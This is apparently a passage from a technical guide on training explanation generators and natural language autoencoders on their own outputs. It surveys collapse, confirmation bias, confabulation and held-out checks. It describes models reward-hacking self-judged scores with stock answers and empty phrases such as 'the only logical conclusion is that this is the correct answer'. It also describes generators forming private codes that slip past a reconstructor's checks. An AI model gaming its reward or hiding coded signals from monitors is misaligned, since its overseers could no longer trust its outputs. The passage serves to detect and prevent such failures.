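A filter's random mistakes slow the loop down, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the generator can learn them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this most clearly in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained a mathematics model without giving it the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers rewarded every solution that reached the most common answer. They updated the model after every batch instead of working in rounds.

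Rewarding the model for agreeing with itself worked well at first. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training, and on two of the three training sets it matched a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, it reached 75% of the final performance of the model trained with correct answers after 400 to 600 steps. Then its accuracy collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the maximum reward because its answers always agreed.

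*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder version of this collapse. The model learned to insert a wrong but consistent final answer, while its reasoning stayed largely intact and its performance on programming and general knowledge tests hardly changed. Models rewarded for confidence instead of agreement did get worse on those tests, because they came to use only a small set of tokens. A collapse can therefore be limited to the part of the output that is scored, and tests of the model's other abilities may not detect it.

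The same danger applies to any explanation score based on agreement, either among candidates or between two models that train together. Natural language autoencoders had this problem in early runs, when the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction improved. A score computed by rerunning the target model is harder to raise by repeating one stock answer, because the target model's response to each edit doesn't depend on what the generator has learned to write.

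Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse by training on the original model's majority answers without updating them. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy, so updating the labels had added risk for little benefit. They could also stop training before the collapse by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems against the correct answers. Developers of explanation generators usually don't have correct answers for such a check.

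### Hard inputs have to stay in

Training on only the easiest third of the hardest problem set also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues selected these problems either by how often the original model solved them or by how many of its solutions agreed, which doesn't require the correct answers. Either way, the model became about as accurate as one trained on the whole set with correct answers.

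This is a good reason to start with easy inputs, but not to leave out the hard ones altogether. Suppose a classifier's output makes sense for 80 papers and looks strange for 20, and the generator explains 50% of the first group faithfully and 10% of the second. The overall rate is 42%. If training on easy cases changes these figures to 70% and 5%, the overall rate rises to 57%, even though the generator has become worse at explaining the strange outputs.

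Selection can hide this kind of change. Feng and colleagues point out that Llama-2 chose among articles as well as summaries, and probably favoured examples that were easy to learn from. The new model was better on average, even though nobody had found a better summary for any article.

A reasonable compromise is to drop only the inputs the model never solves and balance the rest by difficulty. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt every problem 16 times, removed the problems it solved every time or never, and sampled evenly across the remaining levels of difficulty. An explanation loop could also filter and sample by pass rate, but it would have to measure the rates again after each round, because the model can start to solve inputs it always failed before.

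### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own labels can also become more certain of mistakes it was already making, which researchers call *confirmation bias*. This can happen even when the model isn't using a shortcut like giving the same answer to everything, and even while its average accuracy rises.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in a simple case of training with majority voting, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose that for 60% of questions the correct answer is the most likely one and has a probability of 0.6, while for the other 40% it has a probability of 0.2 and is not the most likely. Average accuracy rises from 44% to 60%. But the model stops giving correct answers to the second group of questions, so taking more votes can't recover them.

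The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a safeguard called TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong answer becomes the majority. The survey concludes that such methods reduce confirmation bias but still depend on the model's own answers, so agreement gives "no independent guarantee of correctness".

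Training scores may not reveal this either. Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the correct answers in a mathematics training set with wrong ones. A Llama model's training reward rose similarly however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. It did worse on new problems once at least half the labels were wrong. Qwen models, which had already been trained on much more mathematics, were less affected by wrong labels.

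Reaching the maximum reward quickly was a warning sign. When the researchers trained on only eight problems, a Llama model reached the maximum in 55 steps and improved by 10.8 points on a standard mathematics test. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and improved by 29.7 points. Before training, the models that learned well were already more likely to write reasoning that supported their answers. Supervised training on worked reasoning gave a Llama model the same advantage, while training on final solutions alone did not. The equivalent for an explanation generator would be a seed stage using examples that show how the evidence leads to the explanation, although nobody seems to have tested this.

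Confirmation bias can arise without any retraining. In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) had a model label examples and then put them in its own prompt. Without a filter, this did worse than a prompt containing 16 human-labeled examples in 20 of 32 settings. Keeping only the tenth of examples the model labeled most confidently did better than the 16 human-labeled examples on all but one task, where it matched them, though the researchers chose the best number of examples for each task. In a version that added examples in stages, choosing new inputs only for their similarity to earlier ones made the examples too uniform and biased the model's answers. At least half of each batch had to come from a varied sample, and 80% worked best in most experiments.

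### Losing variety

A generator can become better on the first attempt while losing some of the good explanations it used to write. Song and colleagues tracked how often a model solved a problem at least once in k attempts. Over several rounds of training, this rate rose for small k and fell for large k. They suspect that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers as correct, so training made those answers less likely.

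Suppose the generator writes a faithful explanation 50% of the time for one paper and 10% for another, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average rises from 30% to 45%, but the chance of at least one faithful explanation in ten attempts, averaged over the two papers, falls from 83% to 50%. Later rounds can't recover faithful explanations for the second paper because the generator no longer produces any for the filter to keep.

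Rare explanations can also disappear by chance. If 2% of the passing candidates mention the wording of the title and the developers keep 50 candidates at random, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 mentions it. The generator then gets no examples of such explanations in that round, even though some passed the filter. Fine-tuning rarely reduces a probability to zero, so one such round usually won't eliminate these explanations, but several in a row could.

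Keeping the outputs varied is not enough by itself. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Llama models wrote more varied solutions than Qwen models throughout training but did worse on new problems. The reasoning in the Llama solutions often failed to support the answer. Similarly, varying the explanations for a label doesn't help an explanation loop if they are all wrong.

### When a generator beats its own labels

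Training can also improve on noisy labels without any filter. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, had language models describe features from their own sparse autoencoders. They left each model unchanged and trained only an *adapter*, a small function that turns a feature's direction h into a vector the model can read in place of a word:

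f(h) = αh + b

Here α is a single number and b is a vector. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that makes 4,097 adjustable numbers. The training data were existing machine-written labels for tens of thousands of features.

To test the descriptions on new features of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers had the model write texts from each one and counted how many activated the feature. Every method had six attempts per feature, and only the best counted:

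| Description | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|
| Trained adapter | 71.4% |
| Existing label and five paraphrases | 63.4% |
| Existing label, used six times | 54.8% |
| Same model without a trained adapter | 49.1% |

In an example from the smaller model, a feature's existing label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features shared. Only 2% of the texts written from that label activated the feature, while all of the texts written from the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", did.

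Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy data. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't follow the error in every point, and errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. If 200 points have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the line's typical error at those points is

σ × √(2 / 200) = 0.1σ

The line is about ten times as accurate as the points it was fitted to. Similarly, a small adapter has to learn a general relation between directions and meanings, because it can't memorise which features have bad labels.

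This works only if the learner can't fit the noise. When Pepper and colleagues used an adapter with 16.8 million parameters, its loss was 0.64 on the training labels but 1.74 on new ones, hardly better than the small adapter's 1.79. The errors also have to differ from label to label, because averaging preserves whatever the labels have in common, including mistakes. For example, after training on labels written in capital letters, the adapter produced descriptions in capital letters.

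Filtering needs a score to decide which labels to remove. It can correct a mistake that most labels share if the score detects that mistake. Averaging the labels needs no score, but it adds no information about the target model beyond what the labels already contain.

A theorem by Feng and colleagues covers both effects. It concerns a classifier that learns to choose between two categories from an unlimited number of examples, some with wrong labels. The classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

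1 / (1 + b / a)

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the share is higher. Without a filter, a and b are equal and the limit is 50%, so averaging alone can overcome 40% wrong labels. A filter with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 raises the limit to 67%.

An explanation generator usually doesn't benefit this much from averaging. The classifier predicts the majority label, so it needs only slightly more correct labels than wrong ones. A generator samples its explanations, so if 57% of its pseudo-labels are faithful, about 57% of the explanations it writes will tend to be faithful, and it will need further rounds to improve.

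Averaging alone does not explain the adapter's lead. Its six attempts were separate guesses, while the paraphrases all repeated one label's mistakes, and keeping the best attempt is itself a form of filtering. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the adapter led by 49.2% to 44.7% on one set of features but only 62.8% to 62.2% on another. The existing labels scored slightly higher on the detection test, at 0.821 against 0.814 for the best adapter. The adapter's descriptions are therefore better for writing texts that activate a feature, but not for recognising where it is active.

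Averaging may also explain why SAEExplainer did worse when He and colleagues halved its set of seed labels. With more labels, more of GPT-4o-mini's random errors cancel out. But if GPT-4o-mini tends to describe features too broadly, the generator will learn to do the same, however many labels it trains on. Correcting this requires a score that penalises broad descriptions.

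## Detecting drift and limiting it

Natural language autoencoders, in which a generator turns an activation into text and a reconstructor turns the text back, provide the best measurements of drift so far. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reran the usual training on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Throughout training, a language model judged the explanations for three things:

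- Usefulness. The judge saw only the explanation. It had to answer questions about the source text, pick the text's real continuation from ten options, or predict whether the target model would answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification.
- Source support. The judge compared each claim in the explanation with the source text.
- Writing. The judge saw only the explanation and counted unclear, contradictory and repetitive passages.

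As reconstruction improved, the explanations became more useful, but they also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. An index combining these two faults had a correlation with reconstruction quality of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. This doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes the faults, because two quantities that both rise during training are usually correlated even if neither affects the other. But a developer who watched only the reconstruction score would have seen steady progress and missed the increase in faults.

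The four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models have the same problem. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims, yet the judge could pick the right continuation from the explanation at least 96% of the time. In an example from a Qwen autoencoder, the text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. In the explanation, the name appears as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader still learns that the text is about someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames end in "-ell", as Grizzell does.

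### Why the score allows false claims

The reconstruction score compares the rebuilt vector with the original without checking any claims. If "Ellzell" brings the rebuilt vector closer to the original than "a surname" would, the generator scores higher for using the false name. Training therefore doesn't discourage false details that leave the score unchanged or raise it slightly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected training to reduce confabulation, because removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but confabulation did not decrease.

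An explanation can be faithful to the target model without being supported by the source text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the explanation named a word that the text did not yet contain, and the experiment that changed the rhyme suggests the explanation was right. Lek and colleagues therefore left predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation out of their count. An unsupported claim about the text itself is a clear fault, but a supported one may still be wrong about the target model, because the generator can correctly guess something about the text that the activation does not contain.

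*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim in an explanation. A language model changed one specific claim at a time to a false one, and the reconstructor read the result. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims from the released Qwen autoencoder. This is a lower bound, since a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction clearly depends much more on the general subject than on details. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of its reconstruction quality, while masking the words that carry its content preserved only 4%.

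Many of the details may not be in the activation. Simple decoders trained on the activations were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. A faithful explanation has to leave out any fact missing from the activation, and the generator will learn to do so only if guessing lowers the score more than omitting the fact does.

### Different claims with the same score

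The warm start for these autoencoders uses Claude's summaries of the source texts. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) compared two autoencoders that explain Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on normal summaries and the other on summaries they had asked Claude to fill with false statements.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
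| Variance explained after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

At the end, the explanations in the left column contained about eleven times as many true claims, but reconstruction was almost equally good. Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder given only the part of each summary about the last token reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

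Training did remove content unrelated to the text. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence vanished from the explanations within 100 of the 780 updates. It used up part of the 150-token limit without carrying any information, whereas a false detail that changes with the input can carry some. The study covers one small model and 20,000 documents, and its figures are worse than Anthropic's. Zhang and Turner cite figures of 64% for the share of claims about themes that were true and 24% for claims about details for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, which had a lower reconstruction score than theirs.

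False claims can also become a private code between the two models. Dingeto trained autoencoders on invented stories in which every fact was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Replacing "market" with another place made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was using the wrong word as a signal. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, a form of expert iteration that alternates between fitting the reconstructor and retraining the generator on its best candidates.

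Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code in several ways, such as translating the explanations into French. Those checks would probably miss this code, because a coded word like "market" keeps its meaning in translation. Dingeto detected it with a second reconstructor that had never been given this generator's explanations before. The original reconstructor depended on the coded words 53% to 89% of the time, and the new one only 8% to 23%. Both still depended on true claims.

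### Knowledge that does not come from the activation

A generator can also answer correctly from what it already knows, without reading the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two methods that have a language model answer questions about activations. Neither uses expert iteration, but both face the same problem. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a generator fine-tuned to read Llama's activations was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary Llama model that saw only the input text. A good result on such questions doesn't show whether the generator read the activation.

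To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people. When the facts in the biographies matched what the people's names suggest, the fine-tuned generator named the right country for 72% of people. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people before training the target model, that share fell to 3%, and the generator's answers fitted the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones. The generator was never right when the countries and foods were invented too.

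They then reversed the test, so that the generator knew the biographies and the target model did not. The generator still answered 12% to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none can have come from the target model.

### Changing the reward

A different reward can limit drift without any labels. Lek and colleagues start from a weakness in how the usual reward treats partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the explanation correctly says "horizontal". The reconstructor has to name a single direction. If all vectors have length 1, the lowest expected squared distance it can achieve is

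2 − 2 × (length of the average of the vectors that remain possible)

Left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions. The best achievable distance is therefore 2 with or without the explanation, so the generator gets no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the real activation, and has to work out what the noise was. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" settles it. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

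reward = −½ ∫ (average squared error in the predicted noise) dλ

Here λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, which ranges from −8 to 8. In the example, "horizontal" scores about log 2, or 0.69 nats, as expected for halving the number of possibilities.

The table shows results with the usual reward, followed by those with Flow-NLA:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the text | Score for predicting the target's behaviour |
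|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% | 74.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% | 82.4 → 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% | 73.6 → 69.6 |

Flow-NLA mostly prevented drift rather than correcting existing faults. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so most claims were still unsupported. The new reward does not check claims either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. Besides changing the reward, they scored explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the latest one, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the reward.

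A reward aimed directly at the fault can also fail. Dingeto rewarded the generator for claims that affected the reconstruction, once with rounds of filtering and once with GRPO. The reward rose, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The share of claims that mattered was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after filtering and 2.0% after GRPO. The generator had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

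### What to set aside before the first round

Measurements not used in training revealed all of these problems. Before the first round, developers should set aside some inputs, a score and a scoring model, and never use them to select explanations.

Testing on held-out inputs is an easy way to check whether the generator has merely memorised its training explanations, but the sample must be large enough to compare rounds. For a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is about 10 percentage points with 50 explanations per round and 3.5 points with 400. Testing on new inputs will not reveal errors that the filter scores highly.

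The held-out score should therefore depend on different assumptions from the selection scores, unlike GraphNarrator's tests, which closely resembled its filter. If the loop selects explanations by how well they help predict hidden words and the label, a good choice is to edit the paper and rerun the classifier. This takes a lot of compute for selection but is practical for monitoring. With five edits per explanation, scoring eight candidates for each of 5,000 papers takes 200,000 classifier runs, while checking 400 explanations takes 2,000.

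The edits also need to be checked. One language model that Dingeto used changed exactly one claim only 68% of the time. When it changed more than one, claims appeared about seven times as important as they were. Even when every edit changes exactly one claim, this score misses any cause that the editor never changes.

A held-out scoring model can expose a private code or a style that only the original scorer rewards. Training a second reconstructor or simulator may take as much compute as training the first. A frozen one takes less, but it can score real improvements too low because it has not been trained on the newer explanations. During the first 200 updates of Flow-NLA, the reconstructor's score rose by 38.8 units on the new explanations but by only 5.7 on those from the warm start, because it had adapted to the generator's changing style. A lower score from an independent model therefore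 does not prove that the generator is using a code. In Dingeto's test, the convincing evidence was that true claims kept their effect while the coded words lost theirs.

Choosing the best round by a held-out score is also a mild form of selection, so the final evaluation needs yet another test.

### Planting the true explanation

The strongest check on faithfulness uses a target model whose behavior the developers can already explain. For the paper classifier, they could add an unusual word to the training abstracts of one subject area, train a new classifier on them, and check whether removing the word from test papers changes the label. If so, a faithful explanation of those labels has to mention the word. A generator that produces explanations about agents and rewards instead has failed, even if those explanations score well.

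Each planted cause requires another training run and a new set of reruns, and the check covers only the kind of cause that someone planted. Hase and Potts found that training a model to report hints did not help it describe other influences, so success at reporting a planted word may not carry over to a mixture of citations and phrasing. Developers should also keep planted cases out of the training data, or the generator may just learn to look for odd words.

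Some properties can't be planted with certainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations reveal that Claude suspects a test, but nobody can observe what Claude suspects. They instead changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion, for example by rewriting test prompts to look like real requests. The explanations mentioned testing more or less often, as expected, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. This easier check can show that explanations change in the right direction, but it can't show that any single explanation is correct.

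### Checks to repeat in every round

Developers can test whether explanations are specific to their inputs by swapping explanations between papers in the same category. Suppose a simulator predicts the classifier's label 90% of the time from a paper's own explanation, and 88% of the time from the explanation of another "Reinforcement Learning" paper. The explanations then describe the category and contain almost no information about the individual paper.

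Swaps between unrelated inputs are too easy to detect, so Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured

separation = log P(correct answer | own explanation) − log P(correct answer | swapped explanation)

During training, the separation between a text's own explanation and a swapped one rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4. Most of this increase came from the swapped explanations becoming more misleading. Late in training, a text's own explanation added 0.31–0.49 nats compared with no explanation, while the swapped one subtracted 0.91–1.86. A generator can therefore widen the gap by producing explanations that sound more specific, so developers should also report the result without any explanation.

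Swapping roughly doubles the compute needed for scoring, and an explanation that is specific to its input can pass even if it is wrong about the target model. The pairs also need to be chosen carefully. In one of Dingeto's controls, the swapped activation often came from the same document, so a result that should have been at chance was well above it.

Reading explanations of the same 30 inputs after every round takes perhaps an hour. The sample should include some of the target model's mistakes, and explanations from different rounds should be mixed so that readers don't know which are newer. Readers will notice stock phrases, contradictions and three different names for one person, but they can't tell whether a sensible explanation is faithful. They can also check an automatic judge. In the study of suspected tests, two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge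 on 97%.

Other warning signs take almost no computation to track:

- Average length. In AVPO, it rose along with repetition.
- Variety. One simple measure is the share of explanations that contain the round's most common five-word phrase. Another is the number of different reasons among the candidates for one input.
- The share of inputs with no accepted candidate, measured against a fixed threshold. Developers should calculate it separately for the target model's correct and incorrect outputs.

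These counts detect changes in form. They would miss a generator that writes varied, concise and false explanations.

### When to stop

Longer training gives the generator more opportunity to find weaknesses in the score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. A language model read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when training used the correct answers.

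When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because most of the judges accepted the same empty phrases. A held-out judge of the same kind might accept them too.

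Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping early avoids the collapse but does not fix the weakness. Their stopping point depends on known answers, which a developer of explanation generators has only for planted or verified cases. Those cases are enough to estimate how often the filter passes faithful candidates. The loop should stop when that rate is no longer higher than the pass rate for all candidates. In the earlier example with two kinds of error, this happens after two rounds.

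The estimate needs a few hundred labelled candidates per round, and its accuracy depends on how closely the planted cases resemble the real ones. Without planted cases, a reasonable rule is to stop when the held-out score has not improved for two rounds and return to the last round that improved it.

### What to change when a check fails

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The selection score rises but the held-out score falls | The generator exploits the selection score | Return to the last good round and change the score |
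| Only the original scoring model gives high scores | A private code, or a style that suits this scorer | Replace the scorer and restart from the seed |
| Swapped explanations score almost as well | Explanations describe the label or subject | Select by the gain over a swapped explanation |
| Explanations become longer or repetitive | The score rewards restating a guess | Limit length and penalise departure from the seed |
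| More inputs have no accepted candidate, or variety falls | The generator has lost some explanations | Restart from the seed and sample more for those inputs |
| Explanations leave out planted causes | The evidence or the score does not cover them | Add evidence to the seed, or add verified labels |

Restarting from the seed removes habits the generator has picked up, but requires repeating the training. If the new run uses the same score, it will probably drift in the same direction.

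A penalty for leaving the seed makes each round more cautious. Before filtering, developers can adjust each candidate's score:

adjusted score = score − β log (p(e | x) / p₀(e | x))

Here p₀ is the generator just after the seed stage. With β = 0.1, an explanation that has become 1,000 times as likely loses 0.69 points. The penalty discourages stock phrases that the original generator would rarely have written. It also penalises a faithful explanation that was rare at first, such as one that credits the word "policy", and it preserves the seed's flaws. Every run by Lek and colleagues included such a penalty, yet confabulation still grew under the usual reward.

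If the activation does not contain the facts, changing the generator or the score won't help. Dingeto instead changed the target model, adding small predictors during its training so that chosen words stayed easy to read from its activations. For Pythia-160M, a small model, the words the generator reported were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the predictors. A separate decoder could also identify most of the false claims. The method works only for content chosen in advance, and only developers who train the target model can use it. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. The method also makes information easier to find without showing that the target model uses it.

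### A few verified labels

Rentschler and Roberts found that a self-judged reward can become much harder to exploit when the judge's prompt includes the correct answer for even a small fraction of problems. With answers for 10% of problems, accuracy remained stable in long training runs, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The generator's prompt did not show which problems had a known answer, so an empty phrase that earned a high reward on problems without one could earn a very low reward on problems with one.

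Expert iteration may need more than 1% of its examples verified. The logarithmic reward in that experiment penalizes confident rejection heavily, giving −6.9 for a probability of 0.001 and −0.69 for 0.5, whereas a filter only drops the rejected candidate. If a loop keeps one explanation for each of 5,000 inputs and verifies 50 of them, the other 4,950 pseudo-labels still contain the filter's usual errors. Developers can give the verified examples more weight or use them to correct the filter.

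For explanations, a verified label could be the measured result of an edit, such as whether the classification changes when the word "policy" is removed. Karvonen and colleagues paid $0.90 for each automated investigation. At that price, 50 inputs would cost $45 and 500 would cost $450.

Nobody seems to have tested this in a loop that trains explanations. An edit also gives less information than the answer to a mathematics problem. If removing "policy" changes the label, the filter can reject an explanation that predicts no change. But the edit doesn't show whether the classifier's label depended on the word's meaning or only on the word's appearance in many "Reinforcement Learning" titles in the training data.
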